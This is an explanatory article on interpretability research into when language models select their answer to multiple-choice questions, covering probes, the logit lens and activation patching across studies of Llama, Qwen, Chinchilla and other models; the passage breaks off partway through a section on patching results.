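# When a language model picks its answer to a multiple-choice question, before or as it writes the letter

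## The task, the token positions and the two kinds of evidence

Multiple-choice questions are one of the most common ways to test a language model, because a program can mark a single letter automatically. To answer one, the model must choose an option and write the letter that labels it. The letter comes right after the prompt ends, but we can't see when the model makes the choice. It may choose as soon as it has read the last option, or only during the final computation that also produces the letter. Researchers who have looked inside models disagree about which it is, and they rely on two kinds of evidence. Some experiments show that a model's internal state contains the choice at a given point, and others show that the model's answer depends on what the state contains. Much of the dispute arises because a state can contain the choice without the answer depending on it.

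### The prompt and its places

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) argued for a two-stage account, in which the model first picks the winning option and later finds its letter. The winning option is the one the model ends up choosing, whatever its letter. Their prompts look like the one below, apart from the order of the options. The sign ↵ stands for a newline, which the model reads as a piece of text like any other.

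```
Question: This object is white. What color is this object?↵
Options:↵
(A) brown↵
(B) grey↵
(C) white↵
(D) black↵
↵
Answer: (
```

A model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and it keeps a separate internal state for each one. These are the tokens that matter:

| Place | In this prompt | What the model has read by then |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | "C" in "(C)" | The question, the earlier options and this letter, but not this option's content |
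| Option content | "white" | The question, the earlier options and this option |
| Option boundary | the newline after "white" | The same, plus the sign that the option is complete |
| End of options | the newline after "black" | The question and all four options with their letters |
| Answer prefix | "Answer", ":" and "(" | All the options, plus the call for an answer |
| Last token | the final "(" | The whole prompt; the model predicts the letter from here |

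Some models' tokenizers merge a newline with the full stop before it or the blank line after it, so the end of the options can be a single token that covers both line breaks.

The right-hand column follows from how these models are built. A token can only use information from itself and the tokens before it, so the newline after "grey" cannot reflect that white is an option.

### How information moves through the model

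The vector that the model keeps at each token position has a name, the residual stream. It is a list of a few thousand numbers, and a model passes it through a stack of layers, 28 of them in one of the two models that Wong and colleagues studied and 36 in the other. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of one layer as a sum:

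h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. For each token, attention computes weights over the tokens it can draw on and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Because each layer adds to the stream, whatever an early layer writes can stay there until the end unless a later layer cancels it.

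"When" a model chooses its answer can refer to a token position in the prompt or to a layer in the network, so a claim about timing needs to specify both. Suppose the chosen answer is represented at the end of the options only after layer 20 of 28. Attention can then copy it to the prompt's last token from layer 21 onwards, so the first 20 layers at that token ran without that information.

The rule about earlier tokens only limits what a state could contain. In the prompt above, the question is enough to determine that the answer is white, but the model can't know white's position or letter until it reads the third option. If white had been last, the model could in principle have identified the fourth option as correct one step early, by elimination. When a question requires comparing the options with each other, the end of options is the first place where a full comparison can exist. The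 model could also work out the letter there, since it has read all four options, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Content, list position and letter

In an ordinary prompt, three descriptions pick out the same option. The winner is white, it is third, and its letter is C. Anyone who finds "the third option" in the model's internal state has also found "C", because the third option always carries that letter. To tell them apart, researchers change the labels and leave everything else alone:

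```
(B) brown↵
(D) grey↵
(A) white↵
(C) black↵
```

White is still third, but its letter is now A, and C belongs to black. Reordering the options as well gives every combination that an experimenter needs:

| Options as listed | Winner's content | List position | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) brown, (B) grey, (C) white, (D) black | white | third | C |
| (B) brown, (D) grey, (A) white, (C) black | white | third | A |
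| (A) white, (B) brown, (C) grey, (D) black | white | first | A |
| (C) white, (A) brown, (B) grey, (D) black | white | first | C |

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of studying model internals, includes altered prompts, some with the answer moved, some with random letters and some with both. When both change, copying a state that holds the answer's list position from one prompt into another leads to a different answer than copying a state that holds its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) labels the options Q, Z, R and X in some prompts and 1 to 4 in others. It also moves the correct option through all four places, which makes twelve prompts for every question. A model that always picks the same letter regardless of content gets only a quarter of such a set right.

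Linking a letter to the content beside it is a separate skill, letter binding ("symbol binding" in the papers). A model can get a question wrong because it fails to identify the correct answer, or because it identifies the correct answer but links it to the wrong letter.

### Two recurring tasks

Most of the experiments use two sets of questions. The first is colour copying, which Wiegreffe and colleagues devised to isolate letter binding. The model needs no outside knowledge because each prompt states a fact and asks for it back, for example by saying that corn is yellow and then asking what colour corn is. Every model they tested could name the colour in plain words without error, so any error on the multiple-choice version must come from the format. Wong and colleagues wrote a 100-question version that replaces the object's name with "this object", because a model might otherwise recall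 a banana's colour from training.

The second is ARC-Easy, the easier part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of school science questions. Wong and colleagues used the 2,365 questions with four options. The answer does not appear in the question, so the model has to use some knowledge of its own and compare the options.

Colour copying is easier than ARC-Easy for the smaller models. Mueller and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5 0.5B gets 100 per cent of the colour questions right and 73 per cent of ARC-Easy, while Gemma-2 2B gets 100 and 79. The larger Llama-3.1 8B scores about the same on both, 92 and 93. More importantly, the correct colour option always repeats a word from the question, so an internal signal that seems to mark the correct option may only mark a repeated word. Wong and colleagues raised this problem and added ARC-Easy partly because of it.

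### Reading a state: linear probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal states. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on many questions and save the residual stream at one position and one layer, say the end of options at layer 15.
2. Label each saved vector with the property of interest, such as the winner's list position.
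3. Fit a weight vector w and a number b so that σ(w·r + b) predicts the label, where r is the saved vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a four-way property, fit four weight vectors and take the option with the highest score.
4. Measure accuracy on questions that played no part in the fitting.

Repeating this for every layer and several positions shows where the property is decodable, meaning that such a classifier can read it from the state. For a four-way choice, random guessing would be correct about 25 per cent of the time.

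Probe accuracy can mislead in either direction. A flexible probe can fit accidental patterns in the data, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as well, to see how much of its accuracy remains when there is nothing real to find. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is missing, since the model may store it in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. A probe trained on ordinary prompts could also be detecting either the list position or the letter. To distinguish these, Wong and colleagues ran their trained probes on relabelled prompts, without retraining, and scored the same predictions against both. What a probe learns also depends on whether it is trained on the correct option or the model's own choice, which differ when the model is wrong.

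The logit lens needs no training. After its last layer, a model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns these into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to logits at a middle layer. Wiegreffe and colleagues write it as logits = W·LN(h), where h is the state at that layer, LN rescales it and W is the matrix that the model uses for its final output. Applying the lens to the last token at each layer shows where the logit of C rises clearly above those of A, B and D. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, which is often false, so failing to find the answer at a layer is only weak evidence that it is absent there. The lens also suits the last token better than earlier ones. At the end of the options, for example, the next word is "Answer", so the lens would probably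 show mostly that word.

Both methods only observe. To learn whether a state matters, a researcher has to change it.

### Changing a state: activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the state from another. For example, the clean prompt could be the first row of the table above, where the answer is C, and the corrupted prompt could be the third row, where the answer is A.

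1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one position and one layer overwrite the state with the saved clean one. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
4. See whether the output has moved from A towards C.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as these three runs. Wiegreffe and colleagues also require that the model answer both prompts correctly and that the two answers differ. A state is causally effective if patching it changes what the model writes. In probe-aligned patching, a researcher copies over only the part of a state that a probe reads and leaves the rest unchanged.

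*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", for example, finds the parts of a model that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that register the sentence as English. This matters for multiple choice because the first two rows of the table have the same winning option in the same position and differ only in the letters. A state that stored "third" would be identical in both runs, so copying it across would change nothing, even if the model's answer depended on it entirely.

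The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean states into the corrupted run tests whether a state is *sufficient* to restore the clean answer, while copying corrupted states into the clean run tests whether it is *necessary*. Suppose the last token can pick up the winner either from the end of options or directly from the option's own tokens. Corrupting one source then leaves the answer unchanged, because the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases in which backup components take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and they cite one estimate that the backups recover about 70 per cent of the loss. A patch with no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that has an effect.

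To put a number on the effect, Wong and colleagues use faithfulness, the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch restores:

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit of the clean answer, here C, in the named run. For example, if C has a logit of 18 in the clean run, 10 in the corrupted run and 16 in the patched run, faithfulness is (16 − 10) / (18 − 10), or 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

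Faithfulness has no upper or lower limit. If the patched logit reaches 20, faithfulness is 1.25. This can happen because the patched run combines a clean state with corrupted surroundings, which may lack whatever held C down to 18 in the clean run. Wong and colleagues saw values above 1 and interpreted them as overshoot from a patch that isolates a component strongly promoting the answer. If the patched logit drops to 9, faithfulness is −0.125. The inserted state may clash with its surroundings, or it may contain something that lowers C's logit; Zhang and Nanda note that some model components lower the score of the right answer. Another problem is that the denominator can be close to zero, as Barez and colleagues point out. With a clean logit of 10.5, a corrupted logit of 10 and a patched logit of 12, faithfulness is 4, and a few questions like that can distort an average.

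A less obvious weakness is that the formula tracks only one letter. Suppose that in the corrupted run A has a logit of 17 and C has 10, and that the patch raises every letter by 6. Faithfulness is 0.75, as before, and the model still answers A. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the difference between the two candidates' logits, which would not change in this case. Mueller and colleagues use an even stricter measure on their multiple-choice tasks, counting how often the patched model outputs exactly the token the hypothesis predicts.

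### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can find the winner in a state that the rest of the model doesn't use. Later layers may never read that part of the stream, which can contain leftovers from earlier processing. Or the probe may have found something that only correlates with the winner. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a way to generate hypotheses and interventions as the way to test them.

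There is direct evidence from other tasks that the gap is real. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into many small features. Deleting the features that the probe shared with the model's own computation flipped the output in up to 27 per cent of cases. Deleting an equal number of features that only the probe used flipped it in 6 per cent, against 1 per cent for random features. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested the Pythia models, which have saved copies from different stages of training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest copy, yet pushing the model's internal state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The Pythia result is weaker than it sounds because it comes from one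 author's preprint and one kind of push at one place in the model, and the direction that best reads a variable need not be the one that best changes it.

A probe that reads the answer letter at the last token would succeed whether the model had chosen it long before or only just then, because the letter is about to appear. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied models that reason in writing before they answer. At the same points in the text, they trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time and the second 22.1 per cent, where guessing would get 18.6 per cent. The order reversed with a different model, task and type of probe, so the result is not general. But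 it shows that a probe can succeed because a word is about to appear, as the answer is at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt.

### Three tests of commitment

Commitment is the claim that the model has fixed its answer before it produces the letter. This combines three separate claims, and an experiment can support some of them without supporting the others.

The winner must be **present**. A probe at a stated position and layer should predict the winner on unseen questions, with accuracy well above both chance and that of a probe trained on random labels. It should also be clear whether the probe relies on the option's content, list position or letter.

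The model must **use** the information about which option won. To test this, the state that holds the information is patched from one prompt into another that differs in the property under test, which should move the model's answer towards the option that the patch carries. If the information is present but patching it has no such effect, it may be a leftover that the model doesn't use, or the patch may have missed a second copy.

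Later computation must also not overturn the early choice. A state can influence the answer even when the model ends up writing a different letter from the one that state favoured. The check compares the leading option readable at the early point with the letter the model finally writes, question by question, because high average agreement can hide reversals on the few hard ones. Colour copying is nearly useless for this check because the answer is printed in the prompt, and a model that gets every question right is unlikely to change its choice partway. ARC-Easy is more useful, especially the questions a model gets wrong. If the early signal on one of these favours the correct option but the model writes another letter, either later computation reversed the choice or the signal never recorded the model's own choice.

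## The view that the winner is chosen when the options end

Wong and colleagues place the first stage of their two-stage account at the end of the options, the earliest point at which a model can have compared them all. When they plotted and probed the models' internal states, they found the winner early. When they patched the same states, changing the signal at the end of the options hardly affected the answer. The probing results are good evidence for an early choice on the first of the three tests of commitment, which is whether the winner is present.

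The paper came out as a preprint in January 2026 and in *Findings of the ACL*, which the Association for Computational Linguistics publishes alongside its main conference papers, in July 2026. The two abstracts report the same results, and the later one only drops a sentence about releasing the code.

### Models, questions and training

Both models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers first trained them to predict text and then to follow requests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 28 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. Wong and colleagues trained their probes on 90 per cent of the ARC-Easy questions, about 2,130 of them, and kept the remaining 235 or so for testing.

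They split the data by question, which kept each question's four option boundaries together in either the training set or the test set. The states at those boundaries resemble each other because they all follow the same question text. If they had been divided between the two sets, the score would partly have measured how well the probe recognised familiar questions.

A probe at the end of the options is at high risk of fitting accidental patterns. There is one state per question at that position, which gives the probe about 2,130 training examples, and in both models each example is a vector with more numbers than that. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can match almost any set of labels, including random ones. Wong and colleagues limited this risk by penalising large weights. They chose among seven penalty strengths by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the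 training questions, scoring on the rest and rotating the parts. They warn that the balance of the data, the split and the penalty can all shift a probe's accuracy. Comparisons between layers or token positions, where these choices stay the same, are therefore more reliable than any single accuracy figure.

### Plots of the internal states

The paper starts with principal component analysis (PCA), a way of drawing vectors of several thousand numbers on a flat page. Given a set of saved states r₁ to rₙ with average r̄, PCA finds the direction along which they spread out most:

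u₁ = the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u · (rᵢ − r̄))²

The next direction, u₂, has the greatest spread of any direction at right angles to u₁. Each state becomes a dot whose coordinates are its values along u₁ and u₂. PCA doesn't use labels, and the researcher colours the dots by correctness only afterwards. So if the correct and incorrect options form separate clouds, correctness must correlate with one of the biggest differences among the states.

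The approach follows *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), which used PCA on a different task, where a model reads what belongs to whom and has to recall it. That work found a small set of directions that mostly encode the order in which the items appear, and changing a state along those directions changed which items the model linked. This gave some reason to expect that a model would also track answer options by their order.

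Wong and colleagues plotted the model's states at the letters, at the words of each option and at the newlines after them. The state at a letter can reflect the option before it but not the one after it. On the colour prompts, the letter states separated according to whether the previous option was correct. With the options brown, grey, white and black for a white object, the state at the letter D differs systematically from the states at B and C, because D comes straight after "white".

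The first option looks odd in these plots. When the model reaches its letter, it has read only the question and the line that introduces the options, so whatever distinguishes the states at that letter can't be a judgement about a previous option.

The letter plots suggest that a model has marked an option as correct by the time it reaches the next letter, and that the mark is large compared with other differences between the states. But colour prompts are nearly identical apart from the colours, so there is little else for PCA to find. Wong and colleagues also plotted 200 randomly selected ARC-Easy questions and describe the patterns as harder to see, though some layers, including layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, show hints of a separation between correct and incorrect options. These questions cover many topics, and the topic probably accounts for much of the spread. A probe is a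 better tool here because it searches for the direction that separates correct from incorrect options, even when other differences are much larger.

### A yes/no probe for each option

The per-option probe uses the state at an option boundary to predict whether the option that just ended is correct. Its weights are the same for all four options and every question, and Wong and colleagues fitted it separately at each layer.

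Plain accuracy is a poor measure for such a probe. Three options in four are wrong, so a probe that labelled every option wrong would be right 75 per cent of the time. *Top-1 accuracy* and *AUC* are better measures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions in which the correct option gets the highest score of the four, and guessing would give 25 per cent. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct option scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which may come from a different question. Guessing would give 0.5.

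Suppose the correct option scores 0.9 in one question and the best wrong option scores 0.7, while in a second question the correct option scores 0.6 and the best wrong option 0.4. The correct option ranks first in both questions, so top-1 accuracy is perfect. AUC is below 1.0 because the wrong option at 0.7 in the first question outscores the correct option at 0.6 in the second. An AUC of 1.0 means that a single cut-off separates the correct options from the incorrect ones in all questions.

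On ARC-Easy, the probes detected correctness better at later layers. Wong and colleagues then applied the same probes to the colour questions without retraining them. AUC and top-1 accuracy were both 1.0 from layer 12 to the final layer in Llama (layer 27, counting from zero) and from layer 20 to the final layer in Qwen (layer 35). In the ARC-Easy plots, a possible separation had also appeared at layers 12 and 20 respectively.

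The probe was trained only on school science, yet it ranked all 100 correct colours above all 300 incorrect ones, so the direction it found can't be specific to science vocabulary. Because the scores lie on one scale, the model could in principle identify the winner at a later token by selecting the boundary with the highest score, without going back to the question.

The colour task is a less demanding test than the perfect scores suggest. A probe that had learned to detect how closely an option relates to the question would often pick the right answer to science questions, and would do even better on the colour task, where the correct option repeats a word from the question. Training on ARC-Easy does rule out a probe that looks only for exact repeats. The results on unseen ARC-Easy questions are better evidence that the probe tracks correctness, since those answers don't simply repeat a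 word from the question. The size of the colour set matters less, though a perfect score on 100 questions is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Both models have plenty of layers for an early choice followed by a separate search for the letter. If the verdict on each option is clear by layer 12 in Llama, attention can carry the verdicts to the end of the options at layer 13 and the result to the last token at layer 14. That leaves about 14 of the 28 layers for finding the letter. In Qwen, the corresponding layers are 20, 21 and 22, which leaves about 14 of 36. These estimates are rough, since the verdicts may exist in a weaker or different form before the probe becomes perfect.

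Other researchers have proposed something similar called a "correct answer feature", a direction that scores each option on its last tokens by how good an answer it is. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, describes a limit of this idea. If the question is which of the listed hands would win at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't score the first hand before it has seen the second. Many ordinary questions have the same structure. For example, copper is a good answer to "Which of these conducts electricity best?" unless silver appears later in the list. For such questions, the last tokens of the first option can hold only a provisional score.

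The same post reports that some of the attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) that push Llama models towards the right letter attend strongly to the newline after the correct option. This fits the idea that later tokens collect something from the option boundaries, but the post mentions it only in a list of heads and doesn't test what they take from that newline. The post argues against correct-answer features as the main mechanism.

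A per-option score isn't yet a choice. For a model to have chosen, some state has to represent which option came out on top.

### A four-way probe for the winner

Wong and colleagues looked for such a state with a second probe, which predicts the winner from a single state. It has four classes and turns their scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(wₖ · r + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · r + bⱼ)

For example, scores of 0.1, −0.4, 2.3 and 0.6 would give probabilities of about 0.08, 0.05, 0.73 and 0.13, and the probe would predict the third class. They trained this probe at the end of the options and at each token of the answer prefix, again layer by layer, to compare what was readable before the prefix with what was readable during it.

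At the end of the options, a simple classifier could already decode which one the model ought to pick, before the model had reached "Answer" or the final bracket.

This is stronger evidence than the same result would be at the last token, where the model is about to write the letter. The text right after the last option is a line break or "Answer", regardless of which option is right. Predicting that text doesn't require identifying the winner, so the model must have computed the information for some other reason. It may be preparing for a predictable request for the answer. The signal may also be a by-product of reading the options in light of the question.

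"Immediately after the final option" needs a qualification. The newline after the fourth option doesn't show that the list is over, because a fifth option could follow. The exception is when the tokenizer merges that newline with the blank line after it. But four is the usual number of options, so a model trained on thousands of such lists can reasonably treat the fourth as the last.

The four-way probe can detect the winning option's list position or letter, but not its wording. It has the same four outputs for every question, and the content behind its third output is a colour in one question and a metal or an animal in another. The questions that share this output have in common only that the correct option was third in the list and, in ordinary prompts, was labelled C. Wong and colleagues describe the early signal as the winner in "content space", which could give the impression that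 the model has the answer's meaning, such as "white" or "silver", but not yet its letter. The model's state may hold the wording as well, but showing that would take a different experiment.

### The relabelling test

Wong and colleagues used relabelled prompts to find out whether the probe reads the position or the letter. Here is a made-up question in the style of ARC-Easy, first with its usual letters:

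```
Question: Which of these gives off its own light?↵
Options:↵
(A) the Moon↵
(B) a mirror↵
(C) the Sun↵
(D) a window↵
↵
Answer: (
```

And here is the relabelled version:

```
Question: Which of these gives off its own light?↵
Options:↵
(C) the Moon↵
(A) a mirror↵
(D) the Sun↵
(B) a window↵
↵
Answer: (
```

The Sun is third in both, but its letter has changed from C to D. During training, the probe's third output stood for "third" and for "C" at the same time. On the relabelled prompt it can match only one of them, and the researcher scores the same prediction against both targets:

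| The probe's output | In training this meant | Scored against the old position (third) | Scored against the new letter (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first, A | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | second, B | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | third, C | right | wrong |
| 4 | fourth, D | wrong | right |

The probe will choose output 3 here if it learned to read position, or output 4 if it learned to read the letter. The two targets differ on every question where the winner's letter has changed, so a high score against one on those questions means a low score against the other.

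It helps to know what a low score would look like. There are 24 ways to assign four letters to four options, and in 6 of them the winner keeps its original letter. So if the letters are assigned at random, a probe that reads position perfectly will still match the new letter 25 per cent of the time. A less accurate position probe gives the same figure. Suppose it is right about position 80 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three positions. When the winner keeps its letter, which happens a quarter of the time, the probe matches it 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it matches only by mistake, about 7 per cent of the time:

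0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × (0.20 / 3) = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25

A probe that tracks position should therefore do no better than chance at predicting the letter, however well it tracks position.

At the end of the options, the probe's predictions followed the old position. The letter became readable only later, close to where the model writes its answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the states in between track the winner's place in the list. They note that this agrees with Mueller and colleagues' finding that models keep a variable for an option's place in the list (the position pointer).

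The relabelling test is the main support for the two-stage account. At the end of the options, the probe found the winner's position but no sign of its letter. The model can't output a position, so to get from "third" to "D" it has to go back to the third option and find the letter in front of it. If the state at the end of the options had held the letter, the last token would only have needed to copy it, and choosing and labelling would have been a single step.

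This view also explains how the model could choose early even though the letter appears late. A researcher who searches only the last token for letters will find nothing until the model has done its lookup, and may conclude that the model hadn't yet decided. Wong and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work.

The test is better at showing what is present than what is absent. When the probe follows the position, the position must be in the state. When it fails to follow the letter, the letter may still be there. In the training prompts the two always agreed, so the probe had no reason to separate them and could draw on both. Imagine that it ends up computing

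score(k) = 2 × [the winner's position is k] + 1 × [the winner's letter is k]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. On the relabelled prompt above, output 3 scores 2 and output 4 scores 1, so the probe picks position. It does so on every question where the two disagree, and its score on the letters falls to the level of guessing, although the state holds the letter perfectly well. The same argument applies in reverse at the last token, where success with the letter doesn't show that the position has gone.

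A cleaner test would train a new probe to predict the winner's letter on prompts with randomly assigned letters, so that the probe couldn't use position as a stand-in for the letter. If it failed at the end of the options but succeeded at the last token, that would be much better evidence that the model hasn't yet worked out the letter when it finishes reading the options.

The position signal could also appear without the model choosing between the options. The newline after the last option can draw on the three earlier newlines, each of which carries information about whether its own option is correct. If attention copies this information from the third newline, along with some trace of where it came from, a four-way probe will output "third" even if the model hasn't otherwise compared the options. This hardly matters for the Sun question, because one option is right and the others are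 wrong. It matters more for a question such as the one about copper and silver, because several options could score high and the model would still have to choose between them. The most informative questions would be those where a four-way probe succeeds and the per-option scores are nearly tied.

The answer may also be readable at a position that the model doesn't act on, and the patching results of Wong and colleagues give a concrete reason for caution about the end of the options.

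The relabelling test is also open to doubt because it scores the probe against the correct option, not the model's own choice, and the two can differ substantially. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained separate probes for the correct answer and for the model's own answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The probes for the correct answer were consistently more accurate than the model.

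## The view that the answer is put together at the last token

A model computes its letter from the residual stream at the last token, so its answer must depend on that state, but it may not depend on the states that the early probes read. Researchers who favour a late choice therefore start from the last token, where several groups have found attention heads that bring in information about the right option and turn it into a letter. On this view, the model chooses while it processes that token, within a few middle or late layers.

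Two studies established the view. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three models from 2024 and presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Two papers from 2026 extend the evidence to other models, and one of them also suggests that the model does part of the work before the last token.

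### The components that write the letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues used six topics on which Chinchilla does especially well from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 16,000 exam questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. They couldn't use a 7-billion-parameter version of the model because it scored only 26 per cent, about chance, when it had to give the letter. It scored 32 per cent when they scored it on the wording of the options. The full model scored 68 and 65 per cent respectively. The smaller model seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its letter.

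Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues measured the contribution of these components in two ways.

The *direct effect* is what a component adds to the logits by itself. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final logits are a sum with one term for each component:

logits = W · (output₁ + output₂ + … + output₅₂₀₀) / s

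Here W is the same output matrix as in the logit lens and s is the overall size of the stream at the last layer. To find out whether a component favours one letter over the others, they subtracted its average contribution to A, B, C and D from its contribution to each letter. A head that adds 3 to C and 1 to each of the other letters averages 1.5, so its net direct effect on C is 1.5. A head that adds 2 to all four letters has a net effect of zero. It may help the model answer with a letter, but it doesn't help pick which one.

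The *total effect* also includes a component's effects through later components. Lieberum and colleagues measured it by patching in one component's output from a different question and recording the change in the logit of that question's correct letter. A component can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect if it passes information to later components, which then write the letter.

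Averaged over 128 questions, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80 per cent of all the positive direct effect. These 45 components make up less than 1 per cent of the model. Patching all 45 at once from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the new answer. This joint patch is the best evidence that the set matters, because the results for single components were erratic. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and nearly all 45 had a negative total effect on questions where the answer was B. Lieberum and colleagues couldn't explain either result. They suspect that backup components distorted some of the measurements.

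They sorted the heads into four kinds by where each one attends from the last token:

| Kind of head | Where it attends from the last token | What it seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-letter | The letter of the correct option | Copies that letter to the output |
| Uniform | All four letters about equally | Unclear |
| Single-letter | Mostly one fixed letter, whichever option is correct | Can favour only its own letter |
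| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt | Probably strengthens what is already there |

The kinds of head are not sharply distinct, and the role of the amplification heads is a guess based on their attention patterns and their late position in the network. A single-letter head can't choose an answer by itself, because the state at a letter doesn't reflect the option that follows it. The exception is D, which the model can judge by elimination from the options before it.

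### From the content of an option to its letter

The correct-letter heads do the part of the task that is the same whatever the answer is. They attend to the option letters rather than the options' content, so something must determine which letter they attend to. This is also evidence against a simpler design, in which each option's content tokens pick up the letter in front of them and the last token copies the letter from there, because the heads would then attend to the content.

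Lieberum and colleagues traced that information back through the network. The route they propose runs as follows:

1. While the model reads the options, MLPs mostly after layer 15 strengthen a record of which letter each letter token is. These MLPs behave the same whichever option is correct.
2. Information about each option's wording collects on the last token of its content.
3. At the last token of the prompt, head 18 of layer 24 attends to the end of the correct option's content and brings information from there. Lieberum and colleagues call this a *content gatherer*. Head 51 of layer 19 and head 20 of layer 26 behave in the same way.
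4. Three further heads, in layers 26, 32 and 35, attend mostly to the last two tokens and may clean up or strengthen the signal.
5. The correct-letter heads use the result to attend to the right letter and raise its logit. Head 62 of layer 40 has the largest direct effect of all the components.
6. The amplification heads probably strengthen the letter further.

The link between steps 3 and 5 has experimental support. Lieberum and colleagues took each component's output from a question with a different answer and fed it only into the correct-letter heads. Head 18 of layer 24 had the most consistent effect on which letter those heads attended to. It has a small direct effect and a very large total effect, as you'd expect of a head that acts through other heads. Sometimes the content gatherers split their attention between the ends of two options, which may mean that the model has not clearly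 picked one.

Step 2 is an assumption, and step 6 is a hypothesis. Lieberum and colleagues say they have only partly validated the diagram as a whole, and they describe their analysis of the content gatherers as preliminary.

As in Wong and colleagues' account, the model identifies an option first and then finds its letter. The two accounts differ on where in the prompt the first step happens. In Chinchilla, both steps show up at the last token, the first at layer 24 of 80, less than a third of the way through the network. A model can therefore choose an option late in the prompt and still have most of its layers left for finding the letter.

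### How a correct-letter head finds its letter

An attention head compares a *query*, computed from the token that is receiving information, with a *key* from each token it could draw on. The larger the product of the two, the more attention that token gets. Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many questions and the part that varies:

q · k = (q̄ + Δq) · (k̄ + Δk) = q̄·k̄ + Δq·k̄ + q̄·Δk + Δq·Δk

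The first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they can't favour one. The third could, if the keys marked the correct letter and every query matched that mark. In all the correct-letter heads, only the last term identified the correct letter. The head needs a query that varies with the answer, so the last token must already hold some information about which option was selected.

Lieberum and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts and found that three directions captured roughly 65 to 80 per cent of their variance, depending on the head. Three dimensions are the fewest in which four points can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of a triangular pyramid, and the keys of the four letters formed this shape. The queries pointed towards the key of the correct letter, though less cleanly. When the researchers kept only these three dimensions of the queries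 and keys, the heads worked as well as before.

They guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", and tested this by altering the prompts. Replacing the newlines between options with full stops or semicolons made no real difference, nor did removing the prompt's opening sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the right letter. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

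So the heads probably match partly on an option's place in the list and partly on the particular letters A to D. Nanda, a co-author of the paper, called the tracking of list position "pretty messy" in an informal summary. The best-understood part of the route through Chinchilla works properly only with the usual letters, which is a reason not to treat the route as a general method of answering. This limit may reflect how rarely lists labelled O, E, B, P appear in the model's training text.

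### Patching the last token in newer models

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the layer at which the last token comes to hold the answer. They tested Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, each the best performer in its family. The tasks were colour copying, MMLU and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a sentence. In the main experiments, each prompt began with three worked examples.

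Their main patch uses two versions of the same question. In the first, yellow is the first option and the model answers A, and in the second, yellow is the second option and the model answers B. The researchers copied the last token's state from the second version into the first, one layer at a time, and read off the scores of the four letters. The option tokens kept their original states, with yellow in first place.

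In Olmo, which has 32 layers, a patch well before layer 24 left the answer at A, while a patch at layer 24 or later changed it to B. Results on HellaSwag were nearly the same, with small effects already at layers 22 and 23.

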